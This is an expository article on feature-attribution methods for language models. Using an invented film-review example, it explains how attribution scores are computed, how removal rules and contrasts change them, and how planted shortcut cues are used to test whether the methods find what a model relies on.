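# Spurious surface cues in feature-attribution explanations of language models

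## What a highlighted token can mean

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. For a language model, these methods score each piece of the input text by how much it contributed to the output, and software usually shows the scores as coloured highlights over the words. People look at the highlights to find out why the model answered as it did. But the scores don't show why a piece of text mattered, so readers supply a reason themselves, usually from the wording of the most strongly highlighted text.

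In an invented example, a language model reads the film review "The plot drags and none of the jokes land." followed by the prompt "Sentiment:", and correctly continues with "negative". An attribution method then gives the review's full stop a score of 0.40, "drags" 0.22, and every other word less than 0.10. Puzzling scores like these are common. At least three quite different explanations of the full stop's role fit these scores, and telling them apart requires some terminology.

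### From text to an answer

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Models divide text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). A full stop is normally a token by itself. The model represents each token with an *embedding*, a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of *layers*. Each layer adds to the numbers in the list at every position, so after a few layers the numbers at "drags" also reflect the words before it. The list at one layer and one position is an internal state of the model.

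Information moves between positions through *attention heads*. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a head as a component that selects positions, gathers information from their states and adds the result to the state at the current position. In models that write text from left to right, a head can draw only on the current position and earlier ones. The state at "drags" therefore can't contain anything about the jokes, which come later in the sentence. The full stop is the first position after the whole sentence.

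After the last layer, the model turns the state at the final position into a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit means little by itself. Researchers often use a *logit difference* instead, which is one token's logit minus another's. If "negative" has a logit of 7.5 and "positive" has 4.0, the difference is 3.5, which makes "negative" about 33 times as probable as "positive".

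*Patching* means copying an internal state from one run of the model into another to see what changes. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which the model completes with "Paris", and one about the Colosseum, which it completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs both, then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the state at one chosen layer and position with the state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output changes to "Paris", that one state was enough to determine the answer. If the output is still "Rome", the information that determines the answer is elsewhere. Patching also works on punctuation. An experimenter could copy the state at the full stop of an enthusiastic review into the review about the dragging plot.

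### What people want from the scores

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) represents an attribution as a list of real numbers (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), one for each input token. Some methods compute these numbers by removing or replacing tokens and measuring how the output changes. Others use gradients, which measure how steeply the output responds to small changes in an embedding. With any method, the user must first choose which output to explain and what counts as a feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) identifies this as a particular difficulty for language models.

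Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, lists four practical uses: debugging a prediction, detecting bias, checking that the model draws on the right context, and deciding which inputs to change. In one of its examples, the ungrammatical sentence "The key to the cabinets are", a high score on "cabinets" suggests that the model matched the verb to the wrong noun. *CafGa* (2025), which presents a tool for choosing the size of the scored pieces of text, adds calibrating trust, meaning that users learn when to rely on the model.

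All of these uses require knowing why a token was highlighted as well as which token it was. In the cabinets example, grammar suggests an obvious reason, but a highlighted full stop gives the reader much less to go on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe a user who asks a model for advice and trusts it less when the highlights fall on punctuation instead of content words. In the film example, that user might reject a correct answer from a model that had processed the review correctly. Bau Lab cautions that attribution shows what the model used but not how the model processed it. Bau Lab also warns on the same page that a high score does not prove the token was necessary, so even "used" can be too strong.

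### Three readings of the full stop

The full stop may be a *shortcut*. Perhaps the training data came from a site where disappointed viewers ended their reviews with a full stop, while delighted ones used an exclamation mark or no punctuation. A model trained on those reviews could use a final full stop as evidence that a review is negative.

Alternatively, the full stop may score highly because of what the model stores at its position, in which case the mark itself hardly matters. The model may compute from "drags" and "none of the jokes land" that the review is unfavourable, and store that result at the full stop, where later positions can use it. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found sentiment stored this way at commas and full stops in Pythia-2.8b, a small, older model. However, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues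 (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, found that reliance on punctuation differs sharply between models.

Alternatively, the model may not have needed the token, and the score may be a *method artifact*, produced by how the attribution method computes its scores. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained classifiers on random strings of full stops and commas with random labels. There was nothing to learn, but attribution methods still systematically scored particular marks or positions higher. They trace this bias to the combination of the method, the model and the random seed of the training run, so the term "method artifact" is a slight simplification.

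Kamp and colleagues also repeat a dilemma from earlier work. When a method scores function words above content words, either the model relies on the function words or the method has missed its reliance on the content words. Stored sentiment fits neither explanation well, because the model does rely on information at the full stop, but that information came from the content words. More than one explanation can also apply at once, so a score of 0.40 could be part shortcut, part storage and part artifact.

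The readings lead to different predictions on well-chosen new text. A second negative review with a full stop would not distinguish them, because the model should answer "negative" whichever reading is correct. A favourable review with a full stop is more useful, such as "The cast is superb and every joke lands." (also invented).

If the full stop is a shortcut, it pushes the model toward "negative" here as well, because the model responds to the mark itself. The logit difference in favour of "positive" should then be smaller than it would be with some other ending, and if the shortcut is strong enough, the model will misclassify the review. If the full stop is a storage place, it now stores the information that the review is favourable and pushes the model toward "positive". An exclamation mark could probably store the same information, so swapping the marks should change little, whereas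 patching in the state from the full stop of the negative review should move the answer toward "negative". (An exclamation mark itself signals some enthusiasm, so a real comparison would need more than one substitute.) If the score is an artifact, neither the swap nor the patch should do much, but the method may well highlight the full stop again, because whatever favoured that token or position the first time is still there.

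A reader who concludes from the original highlights that the model marks films down for full stops is predicting that favourable reviews will score lower if they contain full stops. That prediction is right if the model learned this shortcut, but wrong if the model stores the review's sentiment at the full stops or never needed them.

### Two senses of "spurious"

People use the word "spurious" both for real shortcuts and for misread highlights, which are different faults.

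In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link, produced by coincidence or a third factor. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the subject, adapts the idea to classifiers, where it means an association between a class label and an input attribute that is not itself predictive of the label. Researchers tend to use the term more loosely. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) coded an initial sample of 65 papers and found very few that relied on a causal definition. The usual objections to a cue were that it is irrelevant to the task, that it will not generalise to unseen data, that a human would not use it, or that using it does social harm. One of Bell and Wang's cases is a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise a metal marker that radiology technicians place in the corner of chest X-rays, in slightly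 different positions at different hospitals. The first three objections would also apply to a full-stop shortcut, because full stops have no bearing on the quality of the film, the shortcut would fail on a site with other punctuation habits, and a human critic would not use it. Whether it does harm would depend on who tends to write with full stops.

Such a cue is unsound, but the model really does use it. The other sense of "spurious" applies to a cue that only the reader of the explanation takes to be the reason. Here the model may be working soundly while the reader misunderstands it, even if the scores are accurate. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences each from online reviews, with randomly assigned colour intensities on the words, and asked them to rate how important one word in each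 sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. Although the colour showed the word's importance directly, the ratings also varied with the length of the word, the length of the sentence and the word's sentiment, among other things. Schuff and colleagues suggest that a reader may likewise discount a strongly highlighted punctuation mark, because people reason about the model by analogy with their own minds. The study measured how much importance people perceived, not which reasons they inferred, so it supports the point about reasons only indirectly. Still, if readers misjudge importance when the display shows it directly, they are unlikely to be better at inferring reasons that it doesn't show.

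Jacovi and Goldberg describe what they call Trojan explanations, highlights that carry information in a form the reader does not expect. In one of their hypothetical cases, a system highlights commas for one class and full stops for the other. They also tested real systems that first select some of the words and then classify the text from that selection alone. For one such system, on film reviews, a separate classifier could predict the system's decision 58 percent of the time from only the length of the selected text and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. The same statistics for the full review gave 51 percent. The gap is small and does not prove that the system used those statistics, but it does mean that highlighted text can carry information about a decision apart from what its words mean.

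Investigators have to rule out a real shortcut before calling a reader's inference from a highlighted token a misreading. If the model does treat full stops as evidence of a negative film review, a reader who infers this from the highlight is correct. The fault is then in the model, and the remedy is probably in the training data. Someone who knows that models can store sentiment at punctuation could skip this check, dismiss the highlight, and leave a genuine shortcut in place. The attribution alone is a poor guide to which case applies, and Ferrando and colleagues report that popular methods have shown limited ability to detect unseen spurious correlations.

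### Faithful and plausible

A highlighted full stop looks wrong to most people, which is a judgement about the explanation's *plausibility*. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Their worst case is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but false explanation.

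Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an attribution system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People who use this system make better decisions because highlighted punctuation signals a wrong answer, but the highlights don't show how the model reached its answer. In Sun's terms, the system has utility, because it helps people reach their goal, but no faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human opinion of the explanation. People who could judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it would already understand the model and would not need it explained.

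Plausibility doesn't help us choose among the three readings of the film review's highlighting either, because the highlighting is the same, and so equally odd, under all three. More people would like a method that gave "drags" the top score. That method might be more accurate, or it might only match what a human would have underlined.

A high score on the full stop is faithful if the model uses the mark as a shortcut and unfaithful if the score is an artifact. If the model stores sentiment there, whether the score is faithful depends on which intervention it is supposed to predict. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a chosen family of interventions. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered the kind of altered states that the interventions produce.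 Suppose the model stores its verdict at the full stop but could store it elsewhere if the mark were missing. Deleting the mark then changes little, while overwriting the state at that position changes a lot, so the score of 0.40 is misleading about deletion but not about overwriting. Even if a score passes such a test, a reader can still misinterpret it, because the full stop can strongly affect the output without the model treating the punctuation itself as evidence of sentiment.

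An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so some input will always expose a mismatch with the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose asking how faithful a method is, rather than whether it is faithful. They would judge this for a given model and task, or for a given neighbourhood of similar inputs, and then ask whether the method is faithful enough for its intended use.

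## Choosing the output, the contrast and the removal rule

The film review's full stop scored 0.40, but that number means little unless we know what the method compared. Attribution methods compare the model's output on the real text with its output on another input, such as the text with a word missing or a row of zeros. The user chooses this other input or, more often, accepts the software's default.

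### Five formulas

Let *x* be an input of *n* tokens and *f*(*x*) the number to explain, such as the logit of "negative". *Leave-one-out* removes one token and records the change:

LOOᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without token *i*)

Leave-one-out measures how much lower the output would be if only one token were missing. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the reference for judging faster methods, because it depends only on the model's outputs and not on how the network computes them. Leave-one-out needs one extra run of the model per token, and its scores need not add up to the output. In one of the paper's examples, a function multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. Setting any one factor to zero makes the result zero, so each factor scores 24 and the three scores total 72.

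*LIME* removes many random sets of tokens and fits a straight-line approximation to the results. For an altered text *z*, let *z*ᵢ be 1 if token *i* is still present and 0 if it is not. LIME looks for the weights *w* that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(*z*) · [*f*(*z*) − (*w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ)]²

The sum runs over the altered texts, π(*z*) gives more influence to texts that resemble the original, and *w*₀ is a constant. Token *i*'s score is *w*ᵢ, which estimates roughly how much the token's presence adds in texts like the original, assuming that contributions add up. The user has to decide which texts count as similar, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists this choice among the assumptions a study should report.

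*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Write *v*(*S*) for the model's output when only the tokens in a set *S* are present. The formula, as Martin and Haufe (2026) give it in *cc-Shapley*, amounts to:

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here φᵢ is the token's score, the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out token *i*, |*S*| is the number of tokens in the set, and the exclamation marks are factorials (3! is 3 × 2 × 1). The fraction is the probability that exactly the tokens in *S* come before token *i* in a random ordering. The score is therefore the average change in the output when token *i* is added, if the tokens are added in random order. The scores add up to the output with all tokens present minus the output with none. Twenty tokens have more than a million subsets, so software usually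 estimates the scores. One common estimator, KernelSHAP, runs the same kind of regression as LIME with a particular choice of π.

*Gradient times input* avoids removing anything:

GIᵢ = *e*ᵢ · ∇ᵢ*f*(*x*)

The embedding of token *i* is *e*ᵢ, and ∇ᵢ*f*(*x*) is the gradient, a list with one rate of change for each number in that embedding. The dot means to multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products. The result estimates how much the output would fall if this embedding shrank to zero and the output kept responding at its present rate. One forward and one backward pass score every token. But the rate may change as the embedding shrinks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* objects more generally that gradients measure the response to tiny changes, while users usually care about removing a word altogether.

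*Integrated gradients* averages the rate over a whole journey:

IGᵢ = (*e*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢ*f*(*b* + α(*e* − *b*)) dα

The path starts at a baseline *b*, often all zeros. As α goes from 0 to 1, every embedding moves in a straight line from its baseline to its real value, and the integral averages the gradient along the way. Each token's score measures how much of the change in the output comes through that token as all the embeddings move together. In theory the scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*).

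### When either of two tokens is enough

Suppose the score is 1 if the review contains a cue (such as the full stop) or some content (such as "drags"), and 0 if it contains neither. The review contains both, so removing either one leaves the score at 1, and leave-one-out gives each of them 0. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) raises this case against tests that remove tokens one after another, since whichever token is removed first will appear to have no effect.

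Each token has a Shapley value of 0.5, which is its average contribution over the two orders in which the tokens can be added. In each order, the first token raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing.

The two gradient methods differ in the same way. If *c* and *d* are the amounts of cue and content, the smooth function *c* + *d* − *cd* has the required values. Its gradient with respect to *c* is 1 − *d*, which is 0 when the content is fully present, so gradient times input gives 0 to both tokens. Integrated gradients averages 1 − α along the path and gives 0.5 to both. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) presents integrated gradients as a remedy for this flattening, known as saturation. LIME's scores depend on how it weights the four possible texts. With equal weights it gives 0.5 to each token, and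 as the weight on the text with both tokens missing falls towards zero, so do the scores.

Each of these answers is correct. The cue's leave-one-out value is 0 because deleting it does not change this review's score. But a reader who concludes that the model ignores the cue will be wrong about a review with the cue and no content, which also scores 1. The Shapley value of 0.5 is ambiguous, because a model that added half a point for each token would give the same Shapley values, although deleting the cue would then halve the score. Leave-one-out gives the cue 0 in this model and 0.5 in the additive one, so it can be worth computing both leave-one-out and Shapley values.

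### The Attribution Contract

A classifier produces one output per text, whereas a language model writes many tokens, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for a language model have no fixed meaning until the user has settled five things.

| Choice | What the user settles | A setting for the film review |
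|---|---|---|
| Output | Which token or stretch of text to explain | The answer "negative" |
| Eligible features | Which tokens may receive credit | The review's own tokens |
| Generation process | How the model produces text | Left to right, one token at a time |
| Held fixed | What keeps its real value throughout | The prompt "Sentiment:" |
| Score | Which number represents the output | Logit of "negative" minus logit of "positive" |

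Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black." as "Le chien est noir." If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", the words the model has just written, because they help predict what comes next. If the user holds those words fixed, the method keeps them in the input without varying or crediting them, and the credit concentrates on "black". A user could also ask which prompt tokens account for the whole French sentence.

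Nguyen ran integrated gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, with 120 short factual questions. When every token could receive credit, the model's own earlier words received 29 percent, the question 25 percent, the system prompt 10 percent, and formatting tokens the remaining 36 percent. Someone debugging a false statement in a summary might see most of the credit on the model's own words and conclude that the source document played no part. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. When the model's own words could not receive credit, the order of the prompt tokens also changed. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the original, and the two top fives shared a little over half their tokens.

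The choice of score had an effect of similar size. Nguyen computed attributions for the same generated tokens using the logit, probability and log probability as scores, and the resulting rankings correlated at only 0.47 to 0.62. A token's probability depends on every token's logit, so an input word that raises all the logits equally gets credit when the score is the logit but none when it is the probability.

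The choice of what to hold fixed can extend to the inside of the network. OLMoE sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and the selection can change abruptly as integrated gradients moves along its path. The scores then don't add up to the change in the output, as they should in theory. With 200 steps along the path, the median error was 47 percent of that change, against 17 percent when Nguyen froze the selection. The rankings still beat random ones for 91 percent of the generated tokens in a deletion test, so they were not useless despite the error. These results come from one attribution method and answers of at most 16 tokens, and the percentages may well differ for longer texts.

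### Why this token and not that one

The film review's prompt ends with "Sentiment:", which makes both "negative" and "positive" likely continuations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that removing "Sentiment" lowers the logit of "negative" from 7.5 to 3.5 and the logit of "positive" from 4.0 to 0.2, while removing "drags" changes them to 6.9 and 4.6. Leave-one-out on the logit of "negative" gives "Sentiment" a score of 4.0 and "drags" a score of 0.6. Leave-one-out on the difference between the two logits gives them 0.2 and 1.2. "Sentiment" scores high on the first measure because it leads the model to give a verdict at all, but "drags" better explains why that verdict was negative.

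A *contrastive* attribution explains why the model preferred one token, the target, to a named alternative, the foil. In the formulas, *f* becomes the target's score minus the foil's. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives an example in which GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Without a foil, gradient times input tends to highlight the last word before the prediction, here "from". "From" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" fit it equally well. In the contrastive attributions, "dog" favours "barking" when the foil is "crying", and "stop" favours it when the foil is "walking".

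Yin and Neubig also used sentence pairs in which a known word determines the correct grammatical form, as "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". Contrastive scores generally ranked that word higher than ordinary scores did, and the ordinary scores did not always do better than random numbers. The test assumes that the model uses the word a grammarian would point to, so it partly measures plausibility. In a small study, ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 rated more likely. Their accuracy was 61.4 percent with no explanation, 64.0 percent with gradient times input and 65.6 percent with its contrastive version.

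Explaining a contrast between two outputs removes the need to choose between logits and log-probabilities. The difference is the same for both, because the part that depends on the rest of the vocabulary cancels out. But the user has to pick a foil, the alternative against which the answer is compared. That is easy when the only options are "positive" and "negative". With more labels, the same word can favour an answer over one rival but not another, so a highlight published without its foil doesn't show which comparison it explains. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, therefore ask which label a feature is useful for and against which alternative.

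### True to the model or true to the data

Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values all need a *removal rule*, which settles what stands in for a missing token. One option is *conditional removal*, which fills the gap with whatever usually accompanies the tokens that remain. Another is *independent removal*, which fills it from the data at large and ignores the tokens that remain. In symbols, with E for an average over the data, *X* for a random input and *x*ₛ for the tokens kept:

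conditional: *v*(*S*) = E[ *f*(*X*) given that *X* contains *x*ₛ ]

independent: *v*(*S*) = E[ *f*(*x*ₛ with the other positions drawn from *X*) ]

The rules agree when tokens occur independently of one another, which words in a sentence do not. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show what can go wrong with a tiny example. A model reads only token A and outputs 1 if A is present and 0 if it is not. Token B always accompanies A, and the pair appears in half of all texts. For a text that contains both, the values of *v* are:

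| Tokens known to be present | Conditional removal | Independent removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

Under conditional removal, the output with B alone is 1, because a text with B must also have A. The first token added therefore raises the output by 0.5, and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives A and B 0.25 each. Under independent removal, A adds 0.5 in either order and B adds nothing, so A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.

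Janzing and colleagues consider the 0.25 for B an error. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, and that we can set those inputs by hand regardless of how they correlate in the world. Changing B by hand never changes this model's output, so B should get zero.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between independent and conditional removal depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then took hypothetical applicants and set the features that the attribution ranked highest to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from independent removal, because conditional removal had spread credit to features that the model hardly used. An applicant wants to know about the bank's model, so the attribution should be "true to the model".

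For the opposite case, Chen and colleagues used gene measurements from leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then trained a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Here conditional removal recovered more of the 40. A biologist wants to know which genes affect the response, and the model may have picked the wrong one from a group, so the attribution should be "true to the data". Conditional removal can also show that a model depends indirectly on a feature it was not given. When applied to a mortality model trained without body mass index, it still gave that measure credit, through correlated features such as waist size. Chen and colleagues suggest checking in the same way whether a model depends on a sensitive attribute that its designers left out.

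Defenders of conditional removal also object that independent removal feeds the model impossible inputs, such as a text with A but not B. But conditional removal can still give misleading explanations, even though it follows the data. Martin and Haufe describe a blood sugar test in which both diabetes and a large breakfast raise the reading. Breakfast has no effect on diabetes in their example, yet conditional Shapley values make a large breakfast count against diabetes, because it offers another explanation for a high reading. They argue that correcting this requires knowing what causes what.

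Someone asking whether a language model uses a highlighted token should aim to be true to the model, as Chen and colleagues recommend for most explanations of models. In the A and B example, the 0.25 would lead a reader to expect the model to respond to B on its own, which it doesn't. Conditional removal can also hide a token that the model does use. Combined with leave-one-out, it gives A a score of 0, because B implies that A is still there. The same can happen with the film review's full stop. A program that fills the gap at the end of the sentence with the most likely token will usually put a full stop back, so the score will hardly change even if the model has learned a full-stop shortcut.

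### Text the model never saw

Software for language models seldom averages over real data in either way. It usually deletes the token or replaces it with a mask, an "unknown" symbol or a vector of zeros. Deleting "drags" leaves "The plot and none of the jokes land." Ordinary prose contains few sentences like that, so when a model trained on it changes its output, the change reflects both the loss of "drags" and the broken text. Integrated gradients has a related problem because, as Nguyen notes, the points along its path match no real token.

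Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how unusual such texts are to a model. They altered short film-review sentences and counted a result as out of distribution if the model gave it a lower likelihood than 99 percent of the original sentences. For Gemma-2b-instruct, a general-purpose model, between 20 and 81 percent of texts were out of distribution after deletion, depending on which attribution method had chosen the tokens. With mask or "unknown" symbols, the figure was more than 93 percent. For a version of the model that they had fine-tuned on the task, it was at most 2.3 percent under any rule. They interpret this as resilience to damaged text. It may also mean that fine-tuning made the model's likelihoods worse at separating ordinary text from unusual text, which would make this test less reliable for the fine-tuned model.

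Their alternative is *counterfactual replacement*. A second language model, the editor, rewrites the highlighted words so that the sentence stays fluent but should now get the other label. It starts with the top 10 percent of tokens and adds 10 percent at a time until the prediction flips or half the text has changed. An attribution method does well if few replacements flip the prediction. For the general-purpose model, only 1 to 11 percent of the editors' sentences crossed the threshold, and the ranking of attribution methods stayed much the same across editors.

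This changes the question, however, because replacing "drags" with "sparkles" removes a complaint and adds a compliment, so it does not isolate the effect of removing "drags". Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that an editor may flip the label by exploiting a shortcut in the model under study. If the suspected shortcut is a full stop, a fluent rewrite that changes both the words and the punctuation would not show which change affected the output.

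Another option is to train the model on inputs with missing text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, which was trained throughout to fill in masked tokens, so masking part of its input resembles what it saw in training. This doesn't help with an ordinary model that wasn't trained with masks.

### One explanation under two removal rules

The choice of removal rule also affects tests of whether an explanation is any good. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, ran such a test under two rules. They keep the 20 percent of tokens with the highest scores, remove the rest, and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

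share kept = (*s*(kept tokens) − *s*(empty)) / (*s*(full text) − *s*(empty))

Here *s* is the model's prediction score and "empty" means the prompt with no text in it. They then do the same for 50 random sets with the same number of tokens. The *win rate* is the percentage of random sets that the explanation beats, and chance would give 50 percent.

In their illustration, a model scores "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" at 0.78 for positive and an empty text at 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" and deleting the rest gives 0.72, so 79 percent of the signal remains and the explanation beats 92 percent of random sets. Filling the gaps with words from other examples instead gives 0.61, so 39 percent of the signal remains and the explanation beats 68 percent of random sets.

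Basu and Chakraborty repeated this with seven models of up to 8 billion parameters on four English classification tasks, using scores from attention weights and from gradients. In 5 of the 28 comparisons for attention, changing the removal rule moved the win rate across their 55 percent threshold for positive evidence. The largest difference came from Llama 3.2 on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where attention beat 86 percent of random sets under deletion and 43 percent under replacement. Qwen 2.5 scored about 77 percent on the same task under both rules. Deletion more often gave the higher win rate on short texts, but replacement gave the higher one for most models on long film reviews. Changing the rule usually left the verdict the same, but testing with only one rule would not have shown which verdicts depended on it.

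Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method had a win rate below 50 percent against random sets, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. Basu and Chakraborty call these explanations worse than random, which is fair for a win rate of 29.5 percent but not for 49.6. Comparing with random sets is still useful, because almost any deletion damages a prediction and a raw drop can look impressive. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two removal rules and treating disagreement between them as real uncertainty.

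Their test, however, evaluates a set of tokens as a whole, not each token in it. If every word of the film review is one token, the review has ten tokens, and the top 20 percent consists of the full stop and "drags". That pair could beat nearly every random pair because of "drags" alone. To learn anything about the full stop, an experimenter would have to keep "drags" in the pair, replace the full stop with other tokens, and compare the results.

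## Testing the method on cues the model is known to use

Different attribution methods can give the same word very different scores. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which "eastwood" gets the highest score of any token from one method, the lowest from two others and a middling score from a fourth, although all four explain the same output of the same model. A developer who suspects that the model associates the name with one of the labels can't tell which score is right, because nobody knows how the model actually uses the word.

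Bastings and colleagues test attribution methods on models they have trained to use a particular cue. They plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the model has learned it, and check whether each method gives the planted tokens the highest scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that human annotations can't provide this check by themselves.

### Planting a cue

The experimenter first decides what kind of shortcut to plant. Bastings and colleagues used three kinds, built from special tokens that don't occur in the original texts. With a *single-token* cue, a text that contains #0 has label 0 and a text that contains #1 has label 1. With a *token in context*, #0 and #1 decide the label only if another special token is also present. With an *ordered pair*, both #0 and #1 are present, and whichever comes first gives the label. The last two kinds imitate a fault that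 other researchers had found in real classifiers, which largely ignored the rest of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". In such a rating, the "3" means little without the other words, and the words have to come in the right order.

The experimenter then picks real texts at random, inserts the special tokens at random positions and replaces each label with the one the cue dictates. A glowing review that receives #0 becomes a negative example. Bastings and colleagues enlarged each training set by 20 percent with these examples. For the two-token cues, they also inserted one of the special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a special token alone would not mark a text as synthetic.

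Researchers then train two models of the same design, one on the mixed data and the other on the original data, and test both on texts that all contain the cue. If the model trained on the mixed data has learned the cue, it should label nearly all of these texts correctly. The other should label about half correctly, because only the cue predicts the label in these texts. In the experiments, the models trained with the cue never scored below 99.7 percent, and the others scored 50 percent. On ordinary texts, the planted shortcut lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so a developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would probably not have noticed it.

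The experimenter then runs the attribution methods on the synthetic test set and checks where each method ranks the special tokens. *XAI-Units* (2025) offers a stricter test by pairing synthetic data with handcrafted networks, so the correct scores follow from how the network was built. Bastings and colleagues prefer trained models and mostly real text because results from artificial set-ups may not hold for real datasets.

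### Precision at *k*

The main measure is *precision at k*, where *k* is the number of tokens in the cue. It is the share of a method's top *k* tokens that belong to the cue, averaged over the test set *D*:

p@*k* = (1/|*D*|) Σ |top *k* tokens ∩ cue tokens| / *k*

For a single-token cue, the score is the proportion of texts in which the method ranks the cue first. For a pair, a text scores 1 if both cue tokens are in the top two, 0.5 if one of them is, and 0 if neither is. An average of 0.5 could therefore mean that the method finds both tokens in half of the texts and neither in the rest, or that it finds only one of the two in every text.

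Bastings and colleagues also report the *mean rank*, the average number of top-ranked tokens a reader must check to find the whole cue. In one comparison, two methods had similar precision on an ordered pair, 0.56 and 0.60, but covering the pair took the top 13 tokens with the first method and the top 21 with the second. With either method, a developer who reads only the few highest-ranked tokens would usually miss part of the cue.

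### A ranking that changed with the model

Bastings and colleagues tested two kinds of classifier, BERT and an LSTM. BERT is a language model from 2018 that reads a whole text at once. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text token by token and carries a running memory. The three datasets were short film-review sentences, full film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. Combined with three cue types, they gave nine settings for each model.

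One of the methods was the *gradient L2 norm*, which scores a token by the length of its gradient:

GNᵢ = √(sum of the squared entries of ∇ᵢ*f*(*x*))

Unlike gradient times input, it leaves out the embedding and is never negative, so it shows how sensitive the output is to a token but not which label the token makes more likely. The table gives the lowest and highest precision for each method. Integrated gradients started from a mask or "unknown" token, and LIME used 3,000 altered texts.

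| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, single token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

On BERT, the gradient norm scored 0.99 or more in seven of the nine settings, while gradient times input did badly in all of them. Its lowest score, 0.29, is well above the 0.05 expected from randomly ranking the tokens of a 20-token sentence, but a developer who trusted the top highlight in that setting would have looked at the wrong token in about seven sentences out of ten. On the LSTM, gradient times input found all the single-token cues, while the gradient norm scored little more than 0.5 on two-token cues, about what a method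 would get by finding one token of each pair. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its layers add to the state instead of replacing it, but did not test this.

A method that worked for one type of cue did not always work for another. On the LSTM, gradient times input had a precision of 1.0 for single tokens in long film reviews, but 0.35 for a token in context in the same reviews.

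Minor settings affected precision nearly as much as the choice of method. Taking the length of BERT's gradient had worked very well, but averaging its entries instead lowered precision to between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative entries cancel. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team, which averaged the entries, found only 12 to 13 percent of single-token cues. For integrated gradients on long reviews with a single-token cue, precision was 0.99 with a baseline of mask tokens, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding tokens.

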